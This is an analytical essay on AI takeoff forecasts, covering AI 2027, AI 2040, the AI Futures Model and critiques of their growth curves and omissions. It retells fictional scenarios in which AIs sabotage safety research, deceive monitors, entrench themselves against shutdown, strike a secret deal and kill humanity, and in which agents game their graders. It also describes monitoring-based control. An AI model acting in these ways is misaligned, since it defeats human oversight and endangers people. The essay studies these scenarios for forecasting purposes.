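# How forecasts of transformative AI handle effects their models leave out

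## What a scenario forecast is and where it stops

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when it will reach a given level of ability and what the world will look like then. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as a skilled human at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and means any AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

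A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as plausible and usually backed by quantitative models. The best-known example, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is highly detailed. In its scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a leading American model in February 2027. The theft uses about 25 servers, each leaking roughly 4% of the model, and takes less than two hours.

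Most forecasting of AI takes another form, a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster names an event and gives the probability that it will have happened by each year. The median is the year in which this probability passes 50%, and the mode is the single most likely year. AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, also publishes such distributions for the date at which AIs will fully automate software engineering. Other distributions come from surveys of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians are 69 years apart even though the two events sound alike, so the forecast depends heavily on how the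 forecaster words the event. A distribution also doesn't describe what happens before or after the date.

A scenario fills that gap, but a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, concedes this in Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). If a story has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 50 steps, the chance is about 0.5%. Kokotajlo defends the method because writing out every step can show that a possibility is more coherent than its author expected, or that it has plot holes nobody can fix. Two people who disagree about a "fast takeoff" can also at least compare stories. He regards scenarios as a complement to dated probabilities, which he encourages everybody to produce too.

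Planning scenarios, by contrast, describe several futures side by side so that a government or company can ask how a policy would fare in each. *Advanced AI possible futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios for advanced AI. They differ mainly in whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the technology. Each scenario then forks, so the report has ten endings rather than one predicted outcome. Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat AGI forecasts in a similar way. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for agreement on the odds. The RAND review adds that planners should set triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek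 software projects on their own. An observable event like this is called a signpost, and planners name it in advance because it would show that one of their assumptions is failing.

Someone who finds a gap in a set of planning scenarios can write another scenario to cover it. But a scenario forecast follows one line of events, sometimes with a fork near the end, so anything left out of an early step is missing from every later step.

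### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. The story starts in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its own research until, during 2027, they surpass humans at every task. It then splits into a "race" and a "slowdown" ending. The team aimed for predictive accuracy. By their account, they started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than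 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI but gave better than even odds to a later date.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed in July 2026. Larsen is the lead author, with Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In this story the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and companies make all their AI research public. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have come without the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog, describes the result as a wish list. The authors call it primarily a recommendation, and they also use the story to test their own policy, which they call scenario scrutiny. They reason that anyone who tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds will soon notice where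 it is likely to fail and which side effects its supporters have overlooked. They compare Plan A with four alternatives, labelled B, C, D and S.

Part of *AI 2040* is a conditional forecast, meaning a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition is met. AI Futures Project does not expect governments to carry out Plan A, but it does predict what would happen if they did. World output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to its economic model, and by the middle of that decade only 8% of Americans would be in paid work, as reported in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The forecast can't be refuted on the grounds that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to sign. A critic would have to show that something else would happen after they signed, such as an effect that AI Futures Project overlooked. Such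 an oversight would make the prediction wrong, as it would in *AI 2027*, and could also make the advice in *AI 2040* harmful.

### The horizon

Every forecast has a horizon, the date or event after which it no longer models what happens. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) shows how a horizon comes about. Kokotajlo used nearly the same method as the later *AI 2027*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and so on. On 6 August 2021 he posted the years up to 2026, hoping for comments that would help him with 2027, and said he would keep writing until the story reached singularity, extinction or utopia.

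Daniel Kokotajlo never published the continuation of *What 2026 looks like*. In a later note beneath the story, he explained that AI systems took over from humans in his unfinished draft of 2027. He found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to put the rest of the story online first. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI-like systems was then about 2029, so the published part ends a few years before that date. It also ends one year before the takeover, the most important event in his draft.

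Two difficulties limit how far ahead a scenario can forecast. The first is that errors compound, because each period starts from the one before. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* largely extends straight lines through past data on computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, the trends are no longer straight, and the authors think events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. The second difficulty, which the authors raise at October 2027 in the story, is that from then on they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains. They compare this to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. Better data and models would help with the first difficulty, but much less with the second.

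A scenario forecast can continue past its horizon. In 2021 Kokotajlo stopped writing when he reached the hard part. In 2025 he and his colleagues continued through it in *AI 2027*, because they thought much of the project's value would be lost if they ended on an abstract claim that the machines would find some way to win. The later pages are therefore as concrete as the earlier ones but have much less support.

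This also limits what can be concluded from the 2021 post's record, which is good. Kokotajlo foresaw AI systems that reason in text before they answer, and then AI agents, at roughly the right times. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the misses: American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not materialise. All of these predictions concern the period before the horizon. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier post but more technological change, since it has to get more transitions right, including AIs that learn continuously and an intelligence explosion. Measured by technological change, its horizon may be closer than the calendar suggests.

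### Three kinds of omission

An unmodelled effect is a consequence that would matter to a forecast's conclusions but that its model does not represent. Which conclusions it can undermine depends largely on when it occurs relative to the forecast's horizon.

Some factors operate before the horizon but are missing from the model. A quantitative model produces a probability or a date, the model output. Its authors then use judgement to adjust this for what the model omits, and the result is their all-things-considered forecast. In *AI 2027*, the pivotal date is the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. In the story, OpenBrain has one in March 2027. Yet according to a note the authors added in December 2025, factors outside the model had lengthened their medians at the time of publication,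 and Lifland's was 2030. Missing factors affect dates first, and because the rest of the story depends on the coder, a three-year delay at this step postpones everything after it. Missing factors can also change outcomes. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post objects that in *AI 2040* the American government never takes over the AI companies, though it would have strong political motives to do so. If it did, different people would control the technology when superintelligence arrived.

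Other omissions are downstream effects, which follow from events in the scenario but arrive later, often after its horizon. *What 2026 looks like* ends with heavily used chatbots, a booming stock market and no acceleration in world economic growth. Kokotajlo later remarked that many readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had found this about right. He thought they had missed that the AI abilities already in the story would lead to takeover within a year or so, and he invited them to name a necessary ability that was not there in at least weak form. If he is right, a reader who judges the scenario by its last published year will misjudge the outcome.

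Considering downstream effects can also reverse a policy recommendation. Plan S, one of the alternatives in *AI 2040*, freezes AI capabilities while letting chip factories grow slowly under regulation. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls this a mistake. The commenter argues that chips would become more plentiful and more efficient during the freeze, so takeoff would be much faster once it ended. The plan might then do more harm than good, though the harm would not be visible during the freeze.

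Finally, some things do not exist until after the horizon. The epilogue of *AI 2040*, set in a world with superintelligence, gives every person a claim to a share of the resources of space. Another participant in the same discussion asks what would stop religious believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to their creed, a practice that could spread through imitation and competitive displays of loyalty. The result might be lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to leave. A third commenter expects few people to bind themselves so completely. Neither commenter has any data, because no one has yet owned an AI that could do this.

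An omission of this last sort doesn't change the date of superintelligence, but it affects whether the ending is good, and therefore whether the plan is worth following. Replying to a related objection in the *AI 2040* discussion, one of the scenario's authors wrote that by this stage people should mostly be handing such problems to the AIs. Handoff, the point at which humans leave further decisions to AI systems they trust, means the forecaster doesn't have to describe the solutions. But it assumes the AIs are philosophically competent enough to find them, and the same author concedes that such AIs may be very difficult to build and may not emerge by default.

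## What the quantitative takeoff models leave out

The quantitative models behind scenario forecasts use equations to turn estimates, such as the growth of computing power, into a date for each milestone. In December 2025, AI Futures Project released the *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the two separate models for timelines and takeoff that accompanied *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo considers it the best existing model of how AI research could automate itself, though he trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines.

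### The AI Futures Model

The model's main output is a curve that shows how far AI systems can automate and speed up research on AI software. The user supplies the growth of a leading AI company's chips and staff, and estimates of how research responds to both. Some of these estimates are based on data and the rest are guesses, so the program runs many times and produces a distribution of dates. Each run draws new values at random from a range for each estimate.

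Capability enters the equations as effective compute, E. This is the amount of computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable system with present-day methods. It rises when the company trains with more computing power, C, or makes its software more efficient, S:

E = C × S

The forecasters use time horizons to connect E with what AI systems can do. Time horizons are a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of coding tasks that take skilled humans an hour.

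In the coding stage, the forecasters extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the level they think is needed for an Automated Coder, which could replace the company's entire coding staff. Simply extending the trend would miss slower growth in chips and staff, the help that AI already gives to AI researchers, and the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially, so the model allows for all three. The threshold is a guess, and Kokotajlo doesn't know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of a hundred years would be needed.

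Faster coding does not speed up research in proportion, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute into experiment throughput, and neither can fully replace the other, so a company with unlimited automated coders would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. The model also assumes that extra coders get in each other's way, so by default four times as many coders do only twice as much work.

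The next stage automates research taste, T, which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so total research effort is T × X, and software efficiency grows according to

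dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

Here dS/dt is the rate at which S rises, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β were zero, constant research effort would make software efficiency grow exponentially. With a positive β, the company needs more and more effort to maintain the same percentage growth.

The last stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AIs with good taste improve the software that gives their successors better taste. The model lets taste rise in proportion to E^m, where m measures how quickly taste improves with effective compute. Suppose the company adds no chips and its experiment throughput stays constant. E then rises in step with S, and the equation becomes

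dS/dt = constant × S^(1+m−β)

If m is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38% of the simulations that use Lifland's estimates. In his median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence because the company keeps adding chips. The results range from a takeoff of a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives.

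The model's final milestone is ASI, which exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. After that, the curve continues until it levels off at the limits of intelligence. The equations describe skill at AI research, so even the date of ASI depends on converting that skill into general ability, a step the developers call very rough.

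AI Futures Project lists several omissions from its model. The model has no separate term for training data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. If AI-generated data turned out to be a poor substitute for human data, the Automated Coder would probably arrive later. The model also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer than software research, but Lifland thinks they might make a substantial difference within as little as a year. They would make it more likely that superintelligence follows within three years even if taste alone cannot sustain an explosion. A company with vast amounts of AI labour might also switch to research that needs many workers and few chips, which would shorten takeoff further. Lifland uses his judgement to adjust his final forecast for these omissions and for mistakes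 he has not yet found.

The equations also leave out politics, including governments that could restrict AI research and a public that could demand restrictions. A user can simulate a ban on large training runs by lowering the growth of chips, and the model will calculate how much later each milestone arrives. But it can't predict whether a ban would happen, or how the approach of superintelligence would change the odds.

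### Models of the wider economy

The researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model includes both chips and the wider economy. Davidson used a comparison with the human brain to estimate the computing power that AGI would need. He then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model built around three production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the other inputs do not explain. The results determine how much capital, computing power and automation the economy has at the next step, so better AI leads to more output, more investment and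 then better AI again. But the user fixes the paths of labour and total factor productivity in advance, so the model's labour supply would not change if, for example, AI discovered a treatment that let people work ten years longer.

Davidson's own settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of roughly ten years came from correcting the values of quantities already in the model, not from adding a missing effect. A forecaster who looks only for omissions can therefore overlook errors that are just as large.

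*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, also starts from a comparison with the brain but focuses more on investment. Research makes chips and software more efficient, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model divides computing power between training new systems and running existing ones. It also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand chip production or other capital very quickly. Its outputs include economic growth, consumption, investment and the rate of automation. With median parameters, it predicts AGI in 2034.

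Both models give results for the period after AI has fully automated AI research, but AI Futures Project notes that neither model's developers claim to describe that period well. The outputs also leave out much of what people would want to know about it. Total consumption, for instance, doesn't show whether everyone shares in it or a few owners of AI systems take nearly all of it.

### The growth law and its ceiling

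In all of these models, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A single equation captures the most explosive form of this feedback:

dA/dt = g × A^(1+e)

A is capability relative to the starting point, g is the initial growth rate, and e is the strength of the feedback. In the taste-only case above, e equals m − β. If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is positive, moving all the A's to one side and integrating gives

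A(t) = (1 − e·g·t)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks to zero when t = 1/(e·g), and at that moment A becomes infinite.

If, for illustration, A = 1 at the start, g = 1 per year and e = 0.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². Capability first doubles in about seven months, and each further doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This choice isn't extreme for the field, since in the takeoff model that accompanied *AI 2027*, with median parameters, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the last.

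Now suppose the forecaster left out a ceiling. Perhaps no software can use a given set of chips more than 100 times as efficiently as the starting software, so A abruptly stops growing at 100.

| Years from the start | A without a ceiling | A with a ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | infinite | 100 |

Leaving out the ceiling does not change the date on which A reaches 100, so a forecaster who only wants that date can still get it from the model. But after 1.8 years the ceiling determines A, and the model without it is useless. Its solution ends at year two, so entering t = 3 into the formula gives a meaningless value, A = 4, which would imply that the AI had lost nearly all its ability.

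A forecaster could not easily detect the ceiling in advance, even if growth slowed gradually on the way to it. For example, if the growth rate is multiplied by (1 − A/100), capability reaches 10 only about two weeks later than it would without the ceiling, and 50 about eight weeks later. Measurements of AI are much too noisy to reveal a delay of two weeks. An accurate date for A = 100 would not show how high the ceiling was either. Without a ceiling, A reaches 10,000 only about two months after it reaches 100, so two worlds could match a forecast almost to the month and still end up with AI systems that differ a hundredfold in capability.

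The larger models show the same pattern. In Forethought's 2025 study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden explicitly model progress slowing as software approaches the limits of efficiency, so anyone using the model must estimate how far away those limits are. AI Futures Project found that the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat in its model but usually make little difference to the time it takes to reach ASI. They would matter far more for what an ASI could eventually do.

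In a smaller model, uncertainty grows quickly after AI research is automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. By 2035, about three years later, most simulations show AI that is between 1,000 and 10,000,000 times as efficient, a 10,000-fold range.

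### Why growth does not stay explosive

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He treats the point at which the model's curve becomes vertical as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. He considers what that might be, starting with the time each round of improvement takes.

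The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in steps. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes one AI to help produce a better one, whose improvements then feed into the next round. For capability to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before it. If rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, and capability doesn't become infinite by any date. The same is true if every round takes at least a week, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks rounds very likely have some minimum length. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the current way of printing chips would take decades.

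He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens each round, and the explosive formula may fit well for a while. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, it levels off. A model fitted to the accelerating phase would miss both later changes.

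Intelligence explosions could level off at very different heights. One might stop at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started it. The limits of intelligence itself could lie far above all of these. Some discussions describe the AI at the end of an explosion as all-knowing or perfectly rational, which Ord also warns against.

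It is also unclear what A should measure. In several recent models it stands for efficiency, so growth in A means that the same chips can run more AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%. Similarly, an AI with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the benchmark, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

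Measurements also cannot settle which kind of growth is under way. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, a forecaster using the standard equation would predict an infinite value at some future date. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month, the value would never become infinite. Whether it does depends on how the feedback behaves at all future levels of capability, for which nobody has data. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without any explosion, the world would still go through a decade of progress every year.

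Better estimates of the ceiling and of generation time would make these models more accurate, but the models still wouldn't describe the world after takeoff. Their main variable, A, describes how well AI systems do research. When A levels off, the equations have nothing further to calculate, although the effects on everything else may have only just begun. The value of A doesn't indicate what the systems are trying to achieve, who controls them or whether people can still change course, so two societies could have the same A for a century and differ in every other respect.

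| Model | What it includes | Where it stops | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | Chips, staff, automated coding, research taste, software efficiency | Last milestone is ASI; the curve then levels off at the limits of intelligence | A separate limit from data; chip research and production; the wider economy; a shift to research that needs fewer chips |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | Goods and services, chip research, software research, investment | Continues past full automation of AI research, with no claim to describe that period well | AI's effects on labour supply and total factor productivity |
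| *GATE* (Epoch AI) | Investment, consumption, research, automation, costs of rapid expansion | Continues past full automation of AI research, with no claim to describe that period well | How people divide the gains; who controls the AI |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord) | Feedback, generation time, several kinds of ceiling | Capability levels off | Dates; the risks of an explosion and responses to them |

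### The dispute over the growth curve

A curve that becomes infinite can also distort forecasts of milestones well before takeoff, by pulling them towards the date of the infinity. The blogger titotal made this a central complaint in a June 2025 critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model extended the trend in time horizons until it reached a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, not counting any extra speed from AI doing the research.

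On this curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 90% as long as the one before. If the current doubling time is t, the total time for all future doublings is t + 0.9t + 0.81t + ..., or 10t. With a doubling time of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This total doesn't depend on the current horizon, so, as titotal pointed out, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do tasks lasting 15 minutes. The choice of curve therefore largely determined the forecast before the forecasters entered any data on what AI systems can do.

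The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be much further back on the same curve. In the five-month example, this rule would delay the infinite horizon by almost 180 years. The reply removes the absurdity, but it doesn't show that real time horizons follow the curve.

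They offer two arguments that horizons should grow faster than exponentially. First, a superintelligence would do better than humans at coding tasks of any length. Its horizon, which METR defines by how long humans take, would therefore probably be infinite, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Second, long tasks depend heavily on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another. Going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two.

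The argument from the end point is weaker than the forecast needs, because horizons could grow exponentially for years and turn sharply upwards only near superintelligence. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but consider it unlikely. The argument from skills rests on intuition, and the curve only partly matched Lifland's own intuitions when he tested it. He estimated how hard each doubling would be before checking what his answers implied for the curve. By his estimates, the curve is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he found no better function that was equally simple.

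The forecasters also conceded to titotal that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures. When titotal ran the model backwards in time, it implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been without AI, which turned out to be the result of a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program calculated that AI would make research 3.06 times as fast, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. Together, all the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

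The AI Futures Model kept the disputed curve but lowered the median reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%. Its developers now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight than 45%. Yet with median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old model's faster-than-exponential version.

AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this difference to smaller research speed-ups before the superhuman coder arrives. The speed-ups are smaller partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research, which its developers hadn't realised. Another year comes from experiment compute, which the old model left out. Revised parameter estimates account for about one year more, and slower growth in chips and staff for another. The total shift moved the central event of *AI 2027* into the next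 decade, and most of it therefore came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

The shape of the curve still makes a large difference. If Kokotajlo replaces it with a plain exponential and keeps his other estimates, his forecast for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. If he also assumes that horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they seemed to after companies began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) heavily, the forecast becomes 2030. He isn't sure that his other estimates should stay the same in either case.

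More data might show which curve is right, but it is becoming harder to collect. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up on measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost exponentially more to build and to test on humans. By August 2026, as Ord notes, the benchmark's longest tasks took humans 16 hours, and METR said it could not estimate horizons beyond that. Lifland expects growth to become substantially faster than exponential only at longer horizons, of weeks to months.

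## How written scenarios end once superintelligence exists

Forecasters whose equations stop at superintelligence still have to decide how their written scenarios end. Some scenarios end before superintelligence arrives. Others let one decisive event settle the outcome, hand the remaining problems to AIs that people trust, or describe a later world in detail. A single scenario can do several of these. In each ending of *AI 2027*, a decisive event settles the outcome, and the scenario then sketches a few more years. *AI 2040* combines a handoff to trusted AIs with a detailed epilogue.

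### Stopping before superintelligence

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* ended a year before the takeover in his draft. Planners can avoid the difficulty by assuming that superintelligence doesn't come. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) does this in Plateau, the first of the five scenarios in *The future of AI*. Companies run short of high-quality training data around 2026, and their AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the tasks. In 2027 the leading company places its hopes in one last training run, with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

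In one ending, the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool. In the other ending, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. A research collective removes its safeguards in December 2027, a wave of automated hacking follows, and by mid-2029 companies and governments are permanently on alert. The next scenario, Big AI, also reaches its endings in 2029. In one, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

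Plateau assumes a hard ceiling on what AI can do, so 2029 is a reasonable place to stop. But nothing in the story shows that the ceiling would still hold in 2035, so a government planning for that year would have to add that assumption. In Big AI, the harm from a few companies' dominance would depend mostly on how long that dominance lasted after 2029.

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* looks further ahead, to 2035. It describes two futures, one in which developers build powerful AI only as tools under human direction, and one in which decentralised and defensive technologies take priority. Despite the later date, neither describes life with superintelligence, which is the hard part to forecast.

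AI Futures Project also wrote short scenarios for the alternatives to Plan A. In the discussion under the launch post, one of the authors explains that they went into less detail on these and "trailed off, ending ambiguously". The same author still considers Plan S, the long freeze on AI capabilities, a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. But only Plan A has an epilogue, so readers comparing the two plans have a finished story for only one of them.

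### One decisive event

The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a committee vote in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4, the company's most capable AI, is sabotaging their safety work. In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they keep extending its powers, and humans probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027.

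In the story, AI-run factories in special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two governments believe it will serve their countries, but it serves the goals of the two old AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 needs the land people live on. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors. By 2035 its robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun.

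In the slowdown ending, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the system down. They replace it with AIs that reason in readable English, and use these to build an aligned American superintelligence, Safer-4, by April 2028. In July, China's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. A public peace treaty hides the deal from the Chinese government, and a jointly designed AI enforces both agreements. Fusion power, cures for many diseases and a basic income follow in 2029. Around 2030 the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed, and people begin to settle the solar system.

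The slowdown ending of AI 2027 leaves its main political question open. A committee of officials and technology executives controls Safer-4, and it could either give up that power or use it to end democracy. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible and suggests that the members would probably have already settled the matter among themselves in 2028. It also describes its alignment assumptions as optimistic.

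These claims about the years after 2027 have very different support:

| Claim | Ending | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far better than humans at AI research, then at everything else | Both | The timelines and takeoff models |
| Factories reach a million robots a month in 2028 | Both | Rough estimates from car production and wartime conversion of factories |
| The robot economy doubles in about a year or less | Both | Comparisons with car factories, plants, insects and bacteria |
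| Agent-5 and its successor pursue goals inherited from Agent-4 | Race | Arguments about how training shapes an AI's goals |
| The American and Chinese AIs bind themselves to a treaty | Both | A described mechanism, part of which the authors call impossible today |
| Biological weapons kill almost everyone in 2030 | Race | The story itself |
| A bloodless coup brings democracy to China | Slowdown | The story itself |
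| AI-run industry spreads through the solar system by 2035 | Race | The growth comparisons, extended much further |

The third claim matters most for the dates in the race ending, because Consensus-1 kills people when its economy runs out of room. Car factories today produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year, so *AI 2027* argues that a fully robotic economy might copy itself at least as quickly. It adds that robots might eventually match plants and insects, which often double in weeks, or bacteria, which double in hours. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. This would shorten the doubling time from the human economy's 20 years or so to seven or eight months.

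This growth is too slow for what happens next in the story. If robot production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every seven or eight months, it reaches only three or four million a month by early 2030. American factories already build about a million cars a month. Robots are only part of the new economy, but output of this size would hardly fill the economic zones and large parts of the ocean by then, as the new economy does in the story. The doubling time would have to fall to weeks almost at once, a speed the authors mention only as something that might happen eventually. The killing could therefore come years later than 2030 even if the rest of the story were right.

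A forecast that ends in one decisive event can be right about the ending despite many errors of this kind. If the AIs already have control, it matters little whether they use viruses or drones, or act in 2030 or 2040. The conclusion depends on whether humans really lose control around the end of 2027, and whether they could regain it before they die. In December 2027 Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. It then spends two and a half years entrenching itself, while people stop listening to the few who warn about it. An effect missing from the forecast could still save humanity during this time, for example if a second company's AI exposed the plot.

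The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects that stories like AI 2027 treat superintelligence as nearly omnipotent, but few of the steps in its race ending require that. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, and says its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Physical and legal obstacles also slow the superintelligence down, since new medicines still have to go through the American drug regulator and factories still have to build the robots.

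Lee's objection is stronger against the sequence as a whole. Agent-5 and its successor deceive every monitor, win over the generals, keep the newly unemployed content, hide a bargain with a foreign rival and kill almost everyone on Earth on the first attempt. An AI could be much cleverer than any human and still fail at one of these. Even if each step has a high chance of success, the whole plan has only a modest one, as in Kokotajlo's example of a story with 20 steps. But a capable AI could try another route if a step failed, and the story follows just one route. The objection therefore lowers the probability of this plot more than it lowers the probability of takeover.

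In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Safer-4 manages mass unemployment so well that people are happy for AIs to replace them, helps end poverty, and plans a bloodless revolution in China. Readers who doubt that an AI could destroy the world as smoothly as it does in the race ending should doubt this ending for the same reason.

### Leaving later problems to trusted AIs

In *AI 2040*, humans hand over control deliberately, after years of preparation. According to Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, once their systems are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Guards and monitoring software keep these systems inside secure data centres, so people can get useful work out of them without fully trusting them. Billions of copies spend the following years on alignment research. Once governments are very certain that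 the AIs are fully aligned, which the story places around 2040, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government.

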